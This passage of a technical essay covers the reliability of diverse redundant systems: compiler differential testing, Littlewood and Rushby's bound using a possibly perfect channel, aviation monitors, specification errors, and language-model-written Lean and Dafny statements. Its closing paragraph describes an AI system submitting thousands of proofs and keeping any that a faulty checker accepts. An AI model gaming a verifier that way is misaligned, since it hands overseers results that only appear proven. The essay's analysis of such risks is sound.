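They suggest that compilers differ from Knight and Leveson's programs because most compiler bugs occur after the program has been translated into an internal form, which is designed separately for each compiler. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, each compiler then has its own difficulty function, and programs that are hard for one need not be hard for another. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reports over 220 more bugs, found with a different generator, and also reports that independent compilers very rarely return the same wrong answer.

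Comparing a compiler with itself at the same optimisation level is much less effective. *RVISmith* (2025) describes tests of compilers' support for one family of processor instructions. Comparing different compilers or optimisation levels could reveal every new bug, but comparing equivalent programs built by one compiler at one level revealed only four, all of them crashes.

Rare shared failures do not prove independence. Suppose a compiler mistranslates one random program in 5,000 but correctly translates all 300 programs that another compiler got wrong. Its true chance of failing on such a program could still be as high as 1%, 50 times its usual rate. Differential testing also can't detect a bug that every compiler in the comparison shares, so it probably undercounts shared bugs.

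Shared failures do occur. In Regehr (2011), *split vote!*, six C implementations divided three against three over a small program. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, notes that Frama-C's analyser would have broken the tie in favour of the correct answer, so three of the six had made the same mistake. Optimisation was turned off, so it did not cause the mistake, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation. The compilers have separate internal designs, but all must interpret the same language standard.

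Cuoq also found that GCC and Clang, two of the most widely used compilers, made the same error. He had written a program to print examples of a certain rounding error, and it printed none. Both compilers had turned a comparison of two differently rounded results into a comparison of one value with itself. The two outputs agreed, so he noticed the error only because he knew what the program should do. Both compilers appeared to use the same component, LLVM, to generate machine code, so a single bug may have caused both errors. Csmith could not have found this bug, because it did not generate calculations with fractional numbers.

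AI can now write more compilers to compare, but they may be neither reliable nor independent. Regehr (2026) discusses tests in which a C compiler written by Claude mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Most disagreements between such a compiler and an established one would probably come from bugs in the new compiler. If the model had learned from the source code of existing compilers, its compiler might repeat their bugs, and comparing it with those compilers would not reveal them.

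## What a formal proof adds, and what it leaves shared

An assessor can safely multiply the chance that one program fails on a demand by the chance that a second program contains any fault. A formal proof is among the best evidence that a program has no faults, but it shows only that the program meets a written specification. A mistake in the specification may also affect the other program and every other check.

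### Whether a program can fail at all

Testing shows roughly how often a program fails, because the tests are a sample of the demands the program will meet. A proof covers every demand. Rushby, in *What Is Assurance?*, points out that examining software without running it can support a claim about all its executions, such as that none fails, but not a claim about how many fail.

This is hard to reconcile with safety rules that set failure rates. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the example of DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software. It lists 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The second kind is supposed to fail about a hundred times less often, but it is unclear how one more objective, a stricter form of test coverage, could achieve that. Rushby, building on an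 idea of Littlewood's, answers that the extra work makes the software more likely to have no faults.

In this sense a program is perfect if it will never fail in operation. Its probability of non-perfection, or pnp, is the chance that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this is the proportion of the programs a team might have written that would fail on at least one demand. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, but it is perfect only if those requirements are also right.

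### Why the product is a safe limit

The idea arose from work on the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems. The primary one ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was perfect. The secondary one was hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analysed a 1-out-of-2 system of this kind, with an ordinary channel A and a "possibly perfect" channel B.

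The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

B's imperfection does not depend on the demand. It either has a fault somewhere or it doesn't, and this stays the same whichever demand arrives. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the next demand is one that A gets wrong, so

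P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pfd_A × pnp_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻²).

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the second step with two urns. One has a ball for every possible demand, coloured black if A fails on that demand. The other has a ball for every program that B's developers might have written, coloured black if the program is faulty. A draw from one urn doesn't affect a draw from the other.

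The difficulty function gives the same result. A program that fails on demand x is imperfect, so B's difficulty, θB(x), can't exceed pnp_B on any demand. It follows that

E[θA × θB] ≤ pnp_B × E[θA]

An assessor who knows the greatest difficulty of any demand can put an upper bound on how often both members of a pair fail together, but usually has no grounds for giving that difficulty a value. A justified probability of non-perfection (pnp) provides such a value.

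The limit can be very pessimistic because it allows for an imperfect B failing on every demand that A fails on. Suppose B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect B fails on one demand in 1,000. B's average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by A's pfd of 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁸ as the probability that both fail, which would be right only if the channels' failures were independent. If an imperfect B fails on exactly the same demands as A, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵. The product of pfd_A and pnp_B covers this worst case, so the assessor doesn't need to know how far the failures overlap.

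### When perfection is plausible

The result is useful only if B is simple enough for an assessor to believe that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a small program with a formal proof could justify a pnp between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such figures. If the final tests reveal even one failure in B, the assessor can no longer call it possibly perfect, and the developers have to replace it.

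Two complex channels don't qualify. For these, Littlewood and Povyakalo propose that the assessor state a probability that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent. Such a judgement would need evidence, and the experiments with separately written programs suggest it would often be wrong.

An assessor also cannot replace "B is imperfect" with "B's proof is invalid". The first step of the derivation would no longer hold, because a program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong. The proof is evidence for a low pnp, but the pnp must also account for doubt about the specification.

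### When an assessor's doubts are linked

The derivation treats pfd_A and pnp_B as known numbers, whereas an assessor has only estimates, and the same worry may affect both. In this invented example, the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers of both channels understood the reactor well or badly:

| How well the developers understood the reactor | pfd of A | pnp of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
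| Well | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 |
| Badly | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0000324 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000164 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, but the average of the products is 64% higher. The difference is the covariance of the assessor's two uncertain figures. There is dependence again, in the same mathematical form as in Littlewood and Miller's model, with the assessor's uncertainty in place of the varying demands.

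Researchers disagree about what can link doubts about A and B. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the difficulty of particular demands should not link them, because A's failures on some demands are no reason to doubt a proof that covers all of B's. They think the only good reason to link them is a possible fault that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, think that seeing A fail may suggest that the whole problem is hard, and so make the assessor less confident in B. This seems reasonable when the evidence for B's perfection is weak, but less so when that evidence is a thorough proof.

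Littlewood and Rushby handle shared faults by giving them a probability of their own, C, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × pfd_A × pnp_B

where the last two figures now assume that no shared fault exists. British nuclear assessors do not accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for faults common to both channels. With that value for C and the earlier figures for the channels, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels then helps very little. In the example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, B's pnp is 10⁻³, ten times better, and the total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

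### Limits that allow for any link

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives limits that hold however the assessor's doubts about the two claims are related. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻². If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 5% + 5%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷.

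The remaining 10% matters if the assessor needs an average. Nothing in the two claims excludes a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certain to be imperfect, so the same figures limit the average pfd only to about 0.05. The limit improves greatly if the assessor can also rule out extreme values. If A's pfd is certainly below 10⁻³ and B's pnp certainly below 10⁻¹, the formula gives an average of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (The paper prints 10⁻⁵, because of an arithmetic slip in one term.)

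Assessors sometimes multiply pessimistic estimates, hoping that the pessimism will make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the product is a safe upper limit if the assessor raises each average by one standard deviation (the square root of the variance). In the reactor example, this gives 0.0018 × 0.018, or 0.0000324, about twice the true value.

### Nearly perfect is often good enough

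Long periods without failure should make an assessor more confident in B, but the assessor still can't tell a perfect program from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues had found that, with only weak assumptions about B beforehand, even endless successful tests need not increase confidence that it is perfect. They therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd no greater than some tiny value ε. If a reactor's protection system faces 100 demands in its lifetime, a quasi-perfect channel with ε = 10⁻⁴ would have about a 99% chance of handling all of them.

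If B is quasi-perfect, the system fails no more often than B does, which is at most ε. If it isn't, the earlier reasoning applies. Now let p_B be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The limit is

P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + pfd_A × p_B

Successful tests can now reduce p_B, though slowly. In one example with ε = 10⁻⁶, the assessor is 95% confident that at least 90% of programs developed like B are perfect, and 95% confident that at least 7% fail more often than once in about 730 demands. The upper limit on p_B starts at 10% and falls to 4.7% after 1,000 successful demands, mainly because a program with that failure rate would probably have failed by then. After 100,000 successful demands, the limit is still 2.5%. If the assessor is confident only that at least 22% of such programs are perfect, 100,000 successful demands lower the limit from 78% to 74%. Most of the confidence in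 B therefore has to come from its simplicity and from analysis such as formal proof.

### A monitor that acts when it should not

Aircraft can't shut down in flight, so engineers often give a complex operational channel a simple monitor that raises an alarm if the channel behaves unsafely. Littlewood and Rushby extended their result to this arrangement. If we leave aside equipment that both share, the rate of undetected failures is at most the operational channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor can miss one. If the channel fails once in 10,000 hours and that probability is 10⁻³, undetected failures occur at most once in 10 million hours on average.

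False alarms have no such protection, because the monitor can raise one while the operational channel is working perfectly. Their rate is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, multiplied by how often such a fault causes one. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that if false alarms are dangerous, the probability of such a fault may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one.

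American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous specification errors can be. On 12 May 1997, the Airbus A300 stalled several times, and its pilots were struggling to recover. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that an electronic data link had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays for a while. The monitor had done exactly what its specification required, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

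### Errors in the specification

If a specification requires the wrong response to demand x, every program that follows it fails on x, so θ(x) is 1 or close to it. A proof that one of these programs meets the specification will still succeed. The program will also pass tests whose expected answers come from the specification, and a review in which a language model compares the code with the specification. In the 2026 repetition of the launch interceptor experiment, an ambiguity about angles had a similar but milder effect.

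Even a small shared error can outweigh the benefit of the proof. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both channels' specifications contain the same mistake, and that the mistake would affect one demand in 1,000. This adds 10⁻⁵ to the system's average pfd, as much as the product of A's pfd and B's pnp in the first example.

Such errors occur in verified software. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a study that found specification faults in three formally verified distributed systems. It also cites a tool that found ten such faults in six systems written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against conditions stated in the code. Each of the ten would let the verifier accept some incorrect program.

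Rushby considers misunderstood requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Among the hazards of formal verification itself, he ranks mistakes in turning requirements into formal statements first, incompleteness second, and faults in the proof software last. A proof is incomplete, for example, when it assumes exact square roots but the computer rounds them.

### Formal statements written by language models

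Language models can now do much of the proving. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' success rate on one kind of Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But if a model also writes the statement to be proved, the proof can't show that the statement means what the user intended.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often it doesn't. They asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean accepts a statement if it is well formed, whether or not it is faithful to the original. The researchers then had AI judges grade the statements that Lean accepted. People reviewed the rejected statements for the first system in the table, and two other AI models did so for the rest:

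| System | Accepted by Lean | Also accepted by the judges | Confirmed mistranslations, as a share of those Lean accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's error messages | 87% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 94% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 96% | 83% | 1.4% |

The last column gives minimum rates, because it leaves out mistranslations that the judges accepted. When people checked samples of accepted statements from two earlier systems, about 4% were unfaithful. Nobody checked accepted statements from the two newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, and was partly reviewing its own work. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, the newest models almost certainly make far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.2 did with its tools.

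Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 more with writing valid statements than with writing faithful ones. On average, they raised the share of statements that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that the judges rejected as unfaithful. Models that revised programs until an analyser's warnings stopped had a similar problem.

A second judge added little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted. In one sample, both judges accepted 70 statements, and an expert found that three of them were wrong.

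Trying to prove a statement exposes some mistranslations but not others. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum there. If the translator omits "non-empty", the statement becomes false and no sound checker will accept a proof of it. If the translator instead reverses two phrases, "some point has a value at least as high as every other" becomes "for every point, some point has a value at least as high". This is trivially true, since each point can be compared with itself, so Lean will accept a proof of it even though that proof doesn't establish the original theorem.

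A program's specification can go wrong in the same way if it requires too little. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model that wrote Dafny programs with specifications. In 60 of them, the specification was weaker than the correct one, and the program often passed verification anyway. Larger systems do better, and people make mistakes too. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared AI-written specifications with human-written ones for 188 problems. It found that the two were equivalent for 150 problems and that three of the AI's specifications were incorrect. It attributed 16 of the differences to mistakes in the human-written benchmark.

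### What a second specification would add

A second author could write a formal specification from the same requirements without seeing the first. If a computer can prove the two specifications equivalent, any remaining error is one that both authors made. If they made different mistakes, the comparison fails and someone investigates.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula still limits the benefit of this comparison. In an invented example, each author misstates 1% of the clearest nine-tenths of the requirements and 41% of the rest, or 5% overall. Both misstate the same requirement 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The comparison therefore removes at least 66% of the errors, and more if the authors often misread a requirement in different ways.

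The second author could be another language model. Errors by different models are correlated but far from identical, so a second model would still catch some of the first one's mistakes. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, goes too far in arguing that a second model is no independent check because models make errors by the same mechanism.

Comparing specifications also takes work, because two correct ones may look quite different. Zhang and colleagues ran automatic tools on 183 pairs of Lean statements. The judges had accepted both statements in each pair as translations of the same sentence. The tools proved 113 pairs equivalent and could not settle the other 70, so a person would have had to examine more than a third of the pairs.

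Examples with known answers are an easier way to get a second statement of what the user wants. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that test cases exposed every specification defect in its set of 110 Dafny programs, including some in programs that the verifier had accepted. A few defects were found only after the researchers added cases that were supposed to fail. *DafnyCert* instead makes small changes to a verified program, keeps the versions that still pass verification, and runs them. If one gives different results from the original, the specification may be too weak to exclude wrong programs.

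None of these methods helps if both authors rely on requirements that are wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend basing a monitor on the safety argument for the whole system, not on the requirements of the component it watches. They give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines on 8 February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the designers had made the warning system disregard it unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. A monitor that checked whether fuel was properly distributed between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

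### Trusting the proof checker

The software that finds proofs can be more complicated than the program it checks, and a fault in it could make it accept an invalid proof. Rushby wrote in 2009 that all the major verification systems had contained flaws, though he knew of no false result that had been used in a larger project. For a system that needs a pnp of 10⁻⁴, he suggested allowing about 10⁻⁵ for faults in the proof software and most of the rest for wrong or incomplete formal statements.

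Developers can reduce the risk by making every proof depend on a small core, or kernel, that checks each step. The kernel of the HOL Light system has about 400 lines of code, and a stronger version of the same system has proved it sound. Developers can also have a complex prover record its steps so that a separate, simpler checker can confirm them.

A simple checker is a possibly perfect channel, so Littlewood and Rushby's limit applies to it, with invalid proofs as the demands. Suppose a complex prover accepts one invalid proof in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the checker has a fault that could make it accept an invalid proof. Then, on average, at most one invalid proof in 100,000 will get past both. Two complex checkers give no such guarantee, because the same unusual proofs may be hard for both to check.

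How often a checker's faults matter also depends on who submits the proofs. A mathematician with a sound argument is unlikely to trigger an obscure fault by accident. An AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps any that the checker accepts is more likely to find one, especially if the statement is false and so has no valid proof. The good record that Rushby described in 2009 may therefore overstate how reliable checkers are when such systems submit the proofs, which makes a second checker with separately written code more valuable.
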